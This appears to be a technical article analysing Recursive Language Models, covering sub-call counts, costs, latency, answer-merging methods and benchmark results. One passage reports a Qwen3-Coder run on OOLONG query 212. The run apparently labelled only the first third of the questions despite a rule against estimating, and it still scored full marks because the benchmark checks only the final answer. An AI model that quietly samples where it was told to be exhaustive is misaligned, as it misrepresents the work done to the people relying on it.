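With a maximum depth of 3, the root can still use `llm_query` for every sub-call, or answer without any sub-calls. If it uses every level, and the root and every nested RLM each make ten sub-calls, the total is 10 at depth 1, 110 at depth 2 and 1,110 at depth 3, not counting the extra turns that each nested RLM takes.

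Most published results use depth 1, which is also the default in the researchers' library. At this depth, the sub-models can't call other models, and in the GPT-5 experiments they are a different model from the root. The paper's description of a model that "recursively" calls itself therefore only loosely fits its main results. The current version of the paper also tests depths 2 and 3, which raise some scores and lower others.

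### Why a loop can delegate more than an agent

The third flaw that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab identify in Algorithm 2 is that its code can't call a sub-model. Running code and calling a sub-model are separate actions, so the agent has to write out each delegated task itself. To label 1,000 complaints in batches of ten, it would have to write 100 requests. If each request included the complaints, it would also have to copy out the whole file, one token at a time.

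An RLM does the same job with a short loop:

```python
labels = []
for i in range(0, len(lines), 10):
    batch = "\n".join(lines[i:i + 10])
    labels.append(llm_query(instructions + batch))
```

For 10,000 complaints, the root would write the same code, and the loop would make 1,000 calls without any of the complaints entering the root's context window. The researchers call this symbolic recursion and consider it perhaps the most important of the three differences between the algorithms.

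The advantage is largest when the work is quadratic, as when comparing all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 complaints. An agent that wrote 20 tokens for each request would have to write about 10 million tokens, whereas an RLM needs only one loop inside another. The sub-model still has to make each comparison. If each one required it to read 150 tokens, the total would be about 75 million tokens, or $19 at the rate the paper uses for GPT-5-mini. The comparisons would take nearly six days if the calls ran one after another at one second each.

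Symbolic recursion also depends on having the input in a variable. The paper compares the RLM with a version of the agent CodeAct that could call a sub-model from its code but received the whole input in its context window. The prompt for the ordinary version of CodeAct instructs the model to write any data it needs into the code. An agent working this way could loop over the complaints only after copying them into the program. On OOLONG, the version with sub-calls cost an average of $0.85 per task, about twice as much as the RLM.

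*Recursive Language Models* (2026), a slide deck from Stanford, observes that most agent systems treat sub-agents as a tool outside the Python session. But agents can be designed differently. For example, *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes a script to start sub-agents in parallel, which gives it much the same ability as an RLM. On a few tasks, mostly those with longer inputs, the agent answered without starting any sub-agents.

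### A run that labelled a third of the list

In Qwen3-Coder's run on query 212 of OOLONG, a loop made hundreds of calls but still left out most of the input. The file contained 3,182 general-knowledge questions, each belonging to one of six categories, but it didn't label them. The task was to determine whether questions about a "description and abstract concept" were more common than, less common than, or as common as questions with a "numeric value" as the answer. The instructions told the model not to guess, estimate or approximate.

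After inspecting the file, Qwen3-Coder wrote and tested several functions for classifying questions. According to the researchers, it defined a function that made a separate sub-call for each question, which would have required thousands of calls for the whole file. In the turn that produced the answer, it ran four blocks of code and made 382 sub-calls.

The paper prints one of those blocks, and a comment in it proposes to process 1,000 questions "for better accuracy". Rewritten more briefly, its main loop is:

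```python
limit = min(1000, len(questions))
for start in range(0, limit, 30):
    labels = process_batch(questions[start:start + 30])
```

The loop's last batch starts at position 990 and contains 30 questions, so the loop covers 1,020 questions, or 32% of the list. The code then counts the two labels. The loop needs only 34 calls if no batch causes an error. If one does, the code classifies that batch's questions one by one, which may explain some of the 382 calls.

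The final answer, that descriptions were less common than numeric values, was correct. But unless one of the three unprinted blocks labelled the remaining questions, it was an estimate from a sample, which the task had forbidden. The researchers comment only that the model could probably have solved the task with far fewer sub-calls. Labelling all 3,182 questions in batches of 30 would have taken 107 calls, and the run made more than three times as many.

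Sampling often works for this type of question. If 20% of the questions had one label and 15% had the other, a random sample of 1,020 would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. But Qwen3-Coder took the first questions in the file, which are a fair sample only if the file is in random order. A sample also can't give an exact count or establish that two labels are exactly equally common. The benchmark checks only the final answer, so this run scored the same as one that had labelled every question.

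### How many calls are enough

The run on query 212 cost $0.38, less than Qwen3-Coder's average of $0.61 on OOLONG. Qwen3-Coder's correct runs on that benchmark averaged about 500 sub-calls. The researchers report that it makes hundreds to thousands of sub-calls for a single simple task, while GPT-5 makes about ten.

Those averages come from runs in which Qwen3-Coder's prompt included a warning that `llm_query` is expensive to run and an instruction to put as much information as is reasonable into each call. Without this added text, the model tried to use a sub-call for everything and made thousands of calls even for basic tasks.

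The warning suggests two very different amounts of text per call. It recommends about 200,000 characters, but its example splits 1,000 lines into groups of five, which takes 200 calls. The file in query 212 has roughly 310,000 characters, if its questions are about as long as those in a similar file. Processing it would take two calls at 200,000 characters per call, but 637 calls in groups of five lines.

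A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose each question takes 25 tokens and each call also needs 200 tokens of instructions. The sub-models would have to read the following amounts to label all 3,182 questions:

| Questions per call | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,182 | 716,000 |
| 5 | 637 | 207,000 |
| 30 | 107 | 101,000 |
| 100 | 32 | 86,000 |
| 1,591 | 2 | 80,000 |

Sending questions one at a time is wasteful because the sub-models read the instructions 3,182 times. Batches of 30 remove most of that waste. Increasing the batch size from 30 to 1,591 would use only 21,000 fewer tokens, and each sub-model would then have to make 1,591 judgements in one pass, which is the kind of work the RLM was meant to break up. Batches of 30 to 100 therefore seem sensible for short items like these. The prompt for the smaller model Qwen3-8B gives a similar example of 50 to 100 lines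 per call.

A low number of calls isn't always a sign of efficiency. GPT-5 made more sub-calls on BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark with 1,000 documents per question, than any other model tested. More calls don't always help, either. Qwen3-8B tended to make more of them in runs that ended with a wrong answer. Some calls only repeat finished work. In a run that cost $1.12, Qwen3-Coder labelled a list of questions and built its answer in the first turn, then labelled the list again several times.

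### Is the cost comparable?

The abstract of the first version of the RLM paper, from December 2025, promised "comparable (or cheaper) cost per query". The abstract of the May 2026 revision promises only "comparable cost", although the main text still describes average costs as comparable or cheaper. Whether this is true depends on the comparison. These are the average costs per task with GPT-5 in the revised paper:

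| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | $0.13 | Input too long | $0.14 | $0.16 |
| Compaction agent | $1.31 | $0.57 | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | $0.06 | Input too long | $0.85 | $1.11 |
| RLM, depth 0 | $0.18 | $0.44 | $0.37 | $0.69 |
| RLM, depth 1 | $0.11 | $0.99 | $0.43 | $0.33 |

CodeQA contains questions about code bases, and in OOLONG-Pairs the model must find pairs of users whose questions meet certain conditions. The low CodeQA figures for GPT-5 alone and CodeAct are hard to interpret because some inputs exceeded their context window.

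On OOLONG, the RLM cost $0.43 against $0.14 for GPT-5 alone, about three times as much. The researchers describe RLM costs as the same order of magnitude as GPT-5's, which is accurate, but a threefold difference would matter to a company running many queries. The gap is much wider with Qwen3-Coder. The RLM cost ten times as much as the plain model on OOLONG ($0.61 against $0.06) and about twenty times as much on OOLONG-Pairs ($1.02 against $0.05).

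The BrowseComp-Plus inputs were too long for GPT-5 alone, so the researchers estimated what it would cost to have GPT-5-mini read them if it could. The estimate for 6 to 11 million tokens is $1.50 to $2.75, compared with the RLM's average of $0.99. The estimate is conservative in that GPT-5-mini is cheaper than GPT-5. But GPT-5-mini can't read inputs this long, and the RLM is cheaper partly because it doesn't read everything. Among the methods that could do the task, the compaction agent cost $0.57, and a version of CodeAct with a search tool cost $0.71. The RLM with sub-calls cost more than either, and more than twice as much as the RLM without them.

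The most useful cost comparison would be with an ordinary coding agent that uses the same model and keeps the input in a file. The researchers tested one, OpenCode, but do not report its costs. Claude Code, also with the input in a file, cost between $0.98 and $2.99. It cost more than the GPT-5 RLM on all four benchmarks, but it ran on Claude Opus 4.1, so the two companies' different prices affect the comparison.

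Sub-calls don't always raise the cost. On OOLONG-Pairs, the GPT-5 RLM cost $0.33 with sub-calls and $0.69 without them, perhaps because the root model took more turns when it had to do everything itself. But with Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA, the RLM cost $0.92 when it could make sub-calls and $0.18 when it couldn't. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) argues, partly from results on CodeQA, that sub-calls add overhead for only a marginal gain in accuracy.

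### A cheap typical run and an expensive average

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that the RLM cost more than the plain model on average, but its median run was cheaper. A small number of long runs, in which the RLM had trouble finding an answer, raised its average cost.

The OOLONG figures fit this pattern. GPT-5 runs at depth 1 cost $0.43 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.85. Since a run can't cost less than nothing, a standard deviation twice as large as the average means a few runs were very expensive. For example, 44 runs at $0.12 and six at $2.70 would give almost exactly these figures. Most runs would then cost less than the $0.14 that GPT-5 costs alone, but the six expensive runs would make up three-quarters of the total cost.

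The median is a good guide to what one question will probably cost, but budgeting for thousands of questions requires the average and a way to stop the most expensive runs early.

The same unevenness makes it hard to tell how depth affects cost. With GPT-5 on OOLONG, the average cost rose from $0.43 at depth 1 to $1.10 at depth 2, then fell to $0.51 at depth 3. Depth-2 costs had a standard deviation of $3.25 over 50 tasks, so one or two very expensive runs could explain the peak. On BrowseComp-Plus, with 150 tasks, depths 2 and 3 cost a little more than half as much as depth 1.

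### Why RLMs are slow

In the main experiments, each sub-call had to finish before the next could start. The researchers list this among what did not work well, and they attribute the slowest runs mainly to long series of sub-calls. They also caution that their running times depend on the machine, the model provider's speed and how the software handles calls.

The block from Qwen3-Coder's run on query 212 took 112 seconds to label 1,020 questions in batches of 30. In the Qwen3-Coder run that cost $1.12, labelling 787 questions in batches of 100 took 77 seconds. Both took about a tenth of a second per question, probably because the sub-model had to write a label for every question whatever the batch size. Larger batches therefore reduce the number of calls much more than the waiting time. At the first run's rate, labelling all 3,182 questions would have taken nearly six minutes.

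In an independent test, *Think, But Don't Overthink* found much longer delays on an easy needle-in-a-haystack task. DeepSeek v3.2 averaged 3.6 seconds per question on its own, 89.3 seconds as an RLM at depth 1, and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Another model, Kimi K2, averaged 545.5 seconds at depth 2.

The study calls this growth exponential, but three measurements can't establish that. The increase was about 25-fold for the first level and fourfold for the second. The test was small, with 20 questions per setting and one run of each. The plain models already answered every question correctly, so an RLM could only add delay. Even so, a 25-fold difference is too large for a slow connection to explain, and is a good reason not to use an RLM for short, simple questions.

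Longer runs didn't always use more tokens. On the needle task, DeepSeek's average use fell from 25,200 tokens at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, while the time nearly quadrupled. The study suggests that some runs ended early because of formatting errors, while others got stuck making calls to recheck answers the model already had. One DeepSeek run on OOLONG took more than 12 minutes but generated only 11,715 tokens.

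Later software can make calls in parallel. DSPy's `llm_query_batched` function sends a list of prompts at the same time. The researchers' library has batched versions of `llm_query` and `rlm_query`, and developers can limit how many nested calls run at once, according to *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*. If each call of 30 questions takes 3.3 seconds, the 107 calls for query 212 would take about 350 seconds one at a time, or about 36 seconds ten at a time. The number of tokens, and therefore the price, would stay the same.

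Parallel calls help only when no call depends on another's reply. In one of the sample programs in the researchers' prompt, the model reads a book section by section and passes its notes from each section to the next call, so those calls have to run in order.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* also distinguishes between time and cost. When all the sub-agents run in parallel, the time depends on the slowest one, while the cost rises with their number. The largest repeated cost comes from every sub-agent reading the same document. Prompt caching, in which the provider charges less for text it has recently processed, should reduce this cost, but the paper doesn't measure by how much. An RLM would benefit less from caching if its sub-calls each read a different part of the input and shared only the instructions.

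### Limiting the calls in advance

DSPy allows 50 sub-calls per run by default. According to its guide, every prompt in a batch counts towards the limit, and a root model that exceeds it gets an error message directing it back to plain Python. Under this limit, the root could not have made the 382 calls it made for query 212. It could still have labelled the whole list, but only by putting at least 64 items in each call. The limit would also prevent some legitimate work. At 500,000 characters per call, 50 calls can cover about 25 million characters, or a little over 6 million tokens, which is less than the largest inputs in the MIT tests.

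The researchers' library lets a developer limit the dollars, seconds or tokens a run can use. A nested RLM can use only what remains under its parent's limits. These limits are off by default, and the dollar limit works only if the model provider reports its charges.

A stricter solution is to take the decision away from the root. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) proposes a variant called λ-RLM, in which a fixed procedure splits the text into *k* parts, splits each part again, and continues until every piece is small enough for one call. For an input of *n* tokens and pieces of at most *τ* tokens, the number of levels is

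*d* = ⌈log*ₖ*(*n*/*τ*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The procedure then makes *k*ᵈ calls on the pieces. With 10 million tokens, a maximum piece of 100,000 and two parts per split, it needs seven levels and 128 calls. Because every split makes the pieces smaller, the procedure is certain to finish, and a user can calculate an upper limit on the cost before it starts. Under the paper's assumptions about prices, splitting in two is the cheapest option.

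Such a fixed plan avoids the expensive runaway runs but also rules out the very cheap ones. At GPT-5-mini's rate, reading all 10 million tokens would cost about $2.50 every time. GPT-5 answered query 74 for $0.079 because it could search for the name of a stew and read a single document.

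## Combining the results into an answer

After the sub-calls finish, the session holds a set of partial answers, such as 1,000 labels or notes on 80 sections of a report. The root model can merge them with ordinary code or pass them to one more model call. It can also update a running note after each piece, or build a dictionary of answers in which later entries depend on earlier ones.

### Merging with code

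Code works well when the partial results have a fixed form. If the list `labels` has one entry per complaint, two lines count every category:

```python
from collections import Counter
print(Counter(labels))
```

Python counts a million labels as reliably as ten. It can also pick out the complaints labelled "refund", sort them by date or join them into one text. These steps don't change the labels, so a wrong total usually comes from an earlier mistake, made when a sub-model labelled a complaint or the root split the file.

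A test by Prime Intellect supports this. One version of OOLONG gives the label of every item, which leaves only counting and comparing. On 50 of these tasks, GPT-5-mini running as an RLM made no sub-calls, used regular expressions and scored perfectly at every input length. On the version without labels, the RLM did worse than GPT-5-mini with the text in its context window.

Code's weakness is that it processes every reply exactly as written. If one sub-model replies "refund" and another "Refund request", `Counter` puts them in separate categories. A missing label can do more damage. Suppose a sub-model returns 49 labels for 50 complaints, and the code matches labels to complaints by position. Every label after the gap then goes to the wrong complaint. The totals are off by only one, but a list of the customers who want refunds could be mostly wrong for that batch. The root can catch this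 by checking that each batch has as many labels as complaints.

### 8,515 pairs from 131 users

Query 3 of OOLONG-Pairs shows how much code can contribute to building an answer. The model receives 787 general-knowledge questions, along with the users who asked them, and must list every pair of users who have both asked at least one question about a "description and abstract concept" or an "abbreviation". "What does IOC stand for?" counts as an abbreviation question.

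In the $1.12 run that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe, Qwen3-Coder sent the lines to sub-models in eight batches of up to 100. It asked for each label in the form "User ID: classification", so a missing label could not shift the others onto the wrong users. The code then collected each user's labels and kept the users who had at least one of the two types. It found 131 and paired them with two loops, shown here with shorter names:

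```python
pairs = []
for i in range(len(users)):
    for j in range(i + 1, len(users)):
        pairs.append((users[i], users[j]))
```

The second loop starts one place after the first loop's current position, so each pair appears only once. With 131 users, this gives 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. After labelling, the remaining steps, including writing the pairs in the required format, took about 5 milliseconds.

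The code had turned 787 judgements into a list more than ten times as long.

### How one wrong label spreads

The same loops also multiply mistakes. If all 131 users in the list belong there and one wrong label adds another, the code pairs the extra user with each of the 131, creating 131 false pairs. If the code instead leaves out one correct user, 130 true pairs disappear. In a count of questions, a wrong label would change a category's total by one.

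When several users are wrong, the share of correct pairs is roughly the square of the share of correct users. If ten of the 131 users were wrong and ten correct ones were missing, the list would still have 8,515 pairs, but only 121 × 120 / 2 = 7,260 of them would be right. With 92% of the users correct, 85% of the pairs would be correct.

The effect of a labeling error also depends on the query's wording. Query 3 asks for users with "at least one" matching question, so a single false match can add a user who asked twenty questions, none of which match. A missed match does no harm if another match is found for the same user. Other queries in the benchmark ask for users with exactly one question of a certain type, so either a false match or a missed one can change the result.

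The false pairs look just like the true ones, so it is best to check the labels before pairing. The root could ask a second sub-model whether each matching question is labeled correctly. This would probably take only a few more calls, whereas checking the finished list would mean going through 8,515 pairs.

### FINAL and FINAL_VAR

In Algorithm 1, a run ends when the code sets a variable named `Final`. The researchers' experiments used a slightly different method, in which the root ends the run by writing one of two markers in its reply:

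- `FINAL(Maria Dalmacio)` returns the text in the brackets, which the root writes itself.
- `FINAL_VAR(final_result)` returns whatever the session has stored under the name `final_result`.

Either one works for a person's name, but the difference matters for long answers. An RLM that ends with `FINAL` has to write out its answer token by token, so the answer can't be longer than the model is able to write, even if its code has already built the complete answer. The researchers identify this limit as the second flaw in Algorithm 2, which also ends with the model writing out the answer. With `FINAL_VAR(final_result)`, the root writes 23 characters, however long the answer is.

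The answer to query 3 is longer than the file it comes from. The users' numbers have five digits, so each pair takes up 15 characters including the line break, and 8,515 pairs take up about 128,000 characters, compared with 76,803 in the file. In another OOLONG-Pairs run, the code built a list of 18,731 pairs, or about 281,000 characters. It printed the total and the first five pairs before calling `FINAL_VAR`, which is a sensible precaution because the root model would otherwise return the answer without reading any of it.

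Without `FINAL_VAR`, even a model that could write 128,000 characters would have to print the whole list of pairs into its context window and then copy it without error. It would have to print the list in parts, because the software shortens the output.

### How the run on query 3 failed

By the end of its first turn, Qwen3-Coder had stored the full list in `final_result`. The researchers consider this list correct, provided the sub-models labelled every question correctly. Qwen3-Coder tried to return the list with `FINAL_VAR`, but then continued working instead of using it as the final answer.

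The root model spent the next three turns checking the pairs by printing the first and last of them and calculating statistics. On the fifth turn, it started again with new sub-calls, and it repeated the process several more times before the eleventh turn. When the software prompted it for an answer, it wrote one itself instead of returning a variable, and the answer was wrong.

The root had little basis for writing the list from memory, because in the first turn its code had printed only the first 50 lines of the finished answer, less than 1% of the pairs. The researchers suggest that it likely failed because they had not adapted the prompt to Qwen3-Coder and nobody had trained the model to work as an RLM.

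Some checking is reasonable. In query 74, GPT-5 used two sub-calls to check the pageant winner's name and then stopped. Qwen3-Coder had no rule for when to stop. Its later checks also repeated the same method, so they could reveal random labelling errors but not a flaw in the plan.

The markers cause other problems too. Models sometimes put their plan inside `FINAL`, which ends the run before they have done the work. Qwen3-Coder often confused the two markers. If it writes `FINAL(final_result)`, the user receives the words "final_result" instead of the list. The researchers call the method brittle. They added minor safeguards and later corrected such errors in their training data.

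Their prompt may add to the confusion because it calls `FINAL` a function, and `FINAL_VAR(final_result)` looks like a line of Python. The prompt forbids the root to use either in its code, but `FINAL_VAR` appears in the code from the run with 18,731 pairs.

### Other ways to end a run

Two later versions of the RLM make the final answer part of the code. In DSPy, the root calls a function named `SUBMIT`, which ends the run. The developer specifies in advance which values the root must submit and the type of each. Requiring a whole number, for example, rules out a paragraph about the root's next steps but not an incorrect number.

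Prime Intellect starts each session with a variable that has two parts:

```python
answer = {"content": "", "ready": False}
```

The root can write a draft into `content`, print it, and correct it over several turns. The run ends only when the root sets `ready` to `True`. A version of this design could also have helped in query 3, because the software could have returned the latest draft when the root failed to finish.

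To test whether editing a draft helps, the company had models copy passages of about 500 characters. Each passage contained random words, tables, codes or JSON, a common data format full of brackets and quotation marks. The passage was in the root's context window, so the root had to write the first draft itself. GPT-5-mini copied every type of text except codes more accurately as an RLM than on its own, and it improved most on JSON, the hardest type. The test used only 50 passages of each type, so the exception may be due to chance.

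Other models needed instructions. Prime Intellect's own model, INTELLECT-3, copied every type of text less accurately as an RLM until the prompt explained how to print the draft and correct it. It then did better than it had as a plain model. The method is also slower, since a plain model writes the answer only once. If the passage were in the Python session instead of the context window, one line of code could copy it perfectly, with no need to print and correct a draft.

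### Merging with another model call

Code can't easily merge partial answers that need interpretation, so a sub-model can merge them instead. For example, one sample program in the GPT-5 prompt is meant to find out how many jobs the author of *The Great Gatsby* had. It splits the documents into ten parts, sends each part to a sub-model with the question, and then makes a final sub-model call to combine the ten replies.

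A model is useful here because different parts may describe the same job. If one document mentions that he wrote advertisements and another that he worked for an agency in New York, a program that adds up the jobs will probably count two. A model can recognise that they may be one, but only if the replies name the jobs. The sample program sends each sub-model the original question, "How many jobs did he have?", and a sub-model could reasonably reply "two". Nobody could tell from ten such numbers how many jobs were the same. It would be better to ask each sub-model to list the jobs and quote the sentence that mentions each one.

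The sample also instructs the sub-models to answer only if they are confident. This keeps out guesses, but it can lose an answer whose evidence is split between two parts of the input. If neither sub-model answers because it has only half of the evidence, the final call receives neither half.

Another sample program summarises each section of a document and answers the question from the summaries. Like compaction, this can drop a detail needed for the answer. The root can still go back to the original sections if the summaries disagree or leave a gap.

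The replies also have to fit in the final call. With a limit of 500,000 characters per call, 80 sub-models could each return about 6,000 characters. If the replies are longer, the root model can merge them in groups and then merge the results, but each extra round could lose information.

Query 44 of CodeQA suits this method well. In the $0.27 run on its 900,000-token code base, a final sub-call chose the answer from clues that earlier sub-calls had found. The code adapts image-generating models to new subjects or styles, and the task is to decide which of four statements about it is right. Each statement is a paragraph containing several claims. One, for instance, describes a tool for labelling images and adds that a user can train on several graphics cards by changing the configuration file.

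Counting the sub-models' votes in code would have been a poor substitute for the final model's judgment. Most files in a code base are irrelevant to any particular claim, so most votes would be guesses, and a single file can show that a statement is false even if twenty others seem consistent with it. The final model can give that file the weight it deserves, as long as the sub-model that read it reported the relevant lines.

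Zhang, Kraska and Khattab comment that splitting the input and querying each part doesn't always work, but can when the answer doesn't depend on most of the text. Query 44 is only weak evidence that this method works well, because the final call had to choose one of four options, and a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time.

### Carrying a running note

When the order of the text matters, the root can have sub-models read the pieces in sequence and update a note as they go:

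```python
note = ""
for section in sections:
    note = llm_query(
        f"Notes so far: {note}\n"
        f"Update them to help answer: {question}\n\n{section}")
```

The researchers' prompt illustrates this by asking whether Gryffindor won the House Cup in the first Harry Potter book because they were in the lead. Gryffindor trail for much of the story and win through points awarded at the end. A sub-model that read only the last chapter could identify the winner, but might miss how the scores had changed over the year. A running note gives it the earlier events before it starts the chapter.

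In the printed sample, the calls for the earlier sections don't include notes from the sections before them, and each result overwrites the previous one in `buffer`. The final call uses `buffers`, a variable the sample never creates. A root model that copied the program exactly would get an error on the last section, although a capable model would probably notice the problem and fix it.

Even when implemented correctly, passing a note from one sub-model to the next loses information, because each sub-model has to choose what to keep without having read the later sections. In a detective novel, a gardener's muddy boots in chapter 2 may seem irrelevant until chapter 30, and by then the note may no longer mention them. A mistake can also persist, since later sub-models receive the note but not the section it came from.

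One way to stop later sub-models from deleting earlier details is to have code keep a separate note for every section and pass all the notes to each new call. The collection grows with the length of the input, though, and eventually the root model has to shorten it.

### Filling in answers in order of dependency

Some problems have parts that depend on one another but don't form a single sequence. A company's tax bill, for example, depends on its profit, which depends on its revenue and costs. Revenue and costs don't depend on each other, so two sub-models can work on them at the same time. The profit comes next, and then the tax.

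An RLM can store the results in a dictionary, a Python variable that links each name to a value. Here, `layers` lists the parts in the order in which the root can solve them, and `needs` lists the earlier results that each part requires:

```python
answers = {}
for layer in layers:
    for part in layer:
        known = {p: answers[p] for p in needs[part]}
        answers[part] = llm_query(
            f"Solve: {part}\nKnown results: {known}")
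```

Unlike a running note, the dictionary keeps every earlier result exactly as the sub-model returned it, and each sub-model receives only the results it needs. But the dictionary doesn't keep the reasoning behind those results. For example, the sub-model that calculates the profit may have no way to detect that the revenue figure is in thousands and the costs are in millions.

A wrong result also affects everything that depends on it. Suppose a problem has 20 steps, each of which relies on the one before, and a model gets 95% of the steps right. If every error spoils the final answer, the model solves 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of such problems. If a check catches and corrects half of the errors, each step is right 97.5% of the time and the model solves about 60%. Checking each result before passing it on is therefore much more valuable in these problems than in a simple count, where later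 labels don't depend on earlier ones.

The researchers tested this approach on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems that require long chains of reasoning. They used GPT-5.2 with and without hints. The hints advised the model to keep a dictionary of answers, work through the problem in layers of dependency and verify each result before using it in the next layer. The scores are out of 100:

| Method | Without hints | With hints |
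|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2 as an RLM | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The hints raised the RLM's score by 15 points and lowered the plain model's by about 10. One likely explanation is that the RLM could follow the advice with a real dictionary and separate calls, while the plain model had to track all the results in its own reasoning. The hints probably did not just give away how to solve the problems, since that should have helped the plain model too.

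Without hints, the RLM scores higher than the plain model overall but lower in mathematics and computer science. Prime Intellect found a similar problem with GPT-5-mini, which solved fewer mathematics problems as an RLM than with an ordinary Python tool, even though it could have worked the same way in both setups. When the company suggested using sub-calls to break down the problems and check the reasoning, GPT-5-mini made only a few and did worse. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the LongCoT-mini results, because the advice was much less specific than the hints used there and GPT-5-mini is a weaker model than GPT-5.2.

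The LongCoT-mini test can't separate the effect of the dictionary from the effects of the order or the checks, because the hints recommended all three together. The hint writers also knew that the problems had interdependent parts. A root model given an unfamiliar problem has to find these dependencies itself, and if it misses one, it may solve a part before it has the results that part needs.

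## What the tests measured and found

To measure how often an RLM succeeds, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab ran it on five benchmarks and compared it with other ways of handling long inputs. They chose tasks in which the amount of work grows at different rates as the input gets longer, because they expected how much input a model can handle to depend on the task.

### The five benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | Input length (tokens) | What the model has to do |
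|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | 50 | 8,000 to 1 million | Find one phrase or number in unrelated text |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 150 | 6 to 11 million | Answer a question using several of 1,000 documents |
| OOLONG | 50 | 131,000 | Classify a list of questions and compare or count the labels |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 20 | 32,000 | List all pairs of users whose questions meet certain conditions |
| CodeQA | 50 | 23,000 to 4.2 million | Choose the right answer to a question about a code base |

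In S-NIAH, short for "single needle in a haystack", the amount of work required stays the same as the input gets longer. The researchers used it only to study the effect of input length and left it out of their main comparison.

In BrowseComp-Plus, each answer also depends on a small number of documents, but the model has to piece it together from several of them. The full collection has 100,000 documents, including some for each question that look relevant but don't contain the answer. For each question, the researchers picked 1,000 documents at random and made sure to include those with the evidence. A random 1% of the collection probably contains few of the misleading documents, so a keyword search like the one for the Philippine stew is easier than it would be in the whole collection.

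For OOLONG, the researchers used the part called `trec_coarse`, whose lists have about 3,200 questions at 131,000 tokens. The answer to a task can be a label, a user, a date, a comparison or a number. Numbers earn partial credit by the formula

score = 0.75^|*y* − *ŷ*|

where *y* is the true number and *ŷ* is the model's. An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by two scores 0.56. If the true count is 500 and the model answers 490, it is 98% right but scores only 0.06. Comparisons are much more forgiving. In query 212, which had three possible answers, a random guess would have been right a third of the time, and Qwen3-Coder got full marks after apparently labelling only a third of the list. The same quality of labelling can therefore earn everything on one task and almost nothing on another.

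The researchers wrote the 20 OOLONG-Pairs queries themselves. In ten of them, both users must meet the same condition, and five of those ten add a restriction on dates. The other ten set a different condition for each user. All 20 require the full list of pairs, because a program can often calculate the number of pairs without going through them. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are right with the share of true pairs that are listed:

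F1 = 2 × correct pairs / (listed pairs + true pairs)

In query 3, which had 8,515 pairs, a model that listed 100 correct pairs and stopped would score about 0.02. The benchmark therefore tests a method's ability to produce a long answer as much as its ability to read a long input. The researchers classify the task as quadratic, but in query 3 the sub-models had to make only 787 judgements, and ordinary code did the pairing.

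CodeQA comes from a larger collection called LongBench-v2, and random guessing would score 25%.

### The competing methods

The simplest competitor is the model alone, with the whole input in its context window. For GPT-5, the researchers used the medium reasoning setting.

CodeAct, which also has the whole input in its context window, alternates between reasoning and running Python. On BrowseComp-Plus, it had a search tool based on BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. The version of CodeAct with sub-calls had no search tool.

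In the GPT-5 tests of the compaction agent, the cheaper GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries and GPT-5 gave only the final answer.

The comparison also included two coding agents that had the input in a file: the open-source OpenCode, running on GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.1.

### Scores with GPT-5

These are the main GPT-5 results in the May 2026 revision, on a scale of 0 to 100:

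| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | Slightly below the RLM | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The RLM beat GPT-5 alone and the compaction agent on all four benchmarks. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent with the input in a file, did about as well as the RLM on three of the four. It scored slightly higher on BrowseComp-Plus (94.0 to 91.3) and CodeQA (64 to 62). The RLM won by a wide margin only on OOLONG-Pairs, where it scored 58.0 to OpenCode's 4.8.

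The abstract of the May revision summarises the results as median gains over other methods but leaves out OpenCode. The median gain calculated from the scores is about 26% over compaction, 13% over Claude Code and 2% over OpenCode.

These gains are relative, as are most of the percentages in the paper. For example, the researchers report that the RLM outperformed compaction on BrowseComp-Plus by over 29%, which is a difference of 21 percentage points.

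The result on OOLONG-Pairs is harder to dismiss because Claude Code scored 6.5, almost as low as OpenCode, so the weakness isn't specific to one agent or one model. CodeAct, with the list in its window and no sub-calls, scored 24.7. This is possibly because GPT-5 read every question when the list was in its window, whereas an agent with a file may rely on keyword rules. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* gives this explanation for coding agents' mistakes on OOLONG.

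GPT-5 alone scored 0.1, which the researchers rounded up from the 0.04 given in the first version of the paper. A score of 0.04 is equivalent to about two correct pairs out of the 8,515 in query 3. Poor labelling by itself probably wouldn't produce such a low score, because a model that put half the users in the wrong group but wrote out the full list would still get many pairs right by accident. More likely, GPT-5 usually didn't write the list at all.

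With Qwen3-Coder, the RLM also beat compaction on every benchmark, though its lead was smaller than with GPT-5 on all but CodeQA:

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction agent | 50.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 answered twice as many questions as Qwen3-Coder with the same scaffold. In a smaller test on OOLONG, running a third model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, as an RLM raised its score from 30 to 38. The researchers attribute the modest size of the gain to runs in which the model used up its output limit on reasoning before finishing its answer.

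### How much a score on 50 tasks can vary

The paper's results table has a ± after each cost but none after the scores. For a benchmark where every answer is right or wrong, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of the RLM's 62% on CodeQA is √(0.62 × 0.38/50), or 6.9 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so a new set of 50 similar questions could give a score from 49% to 75%. OpenCode scored 64%, a difference of one question.

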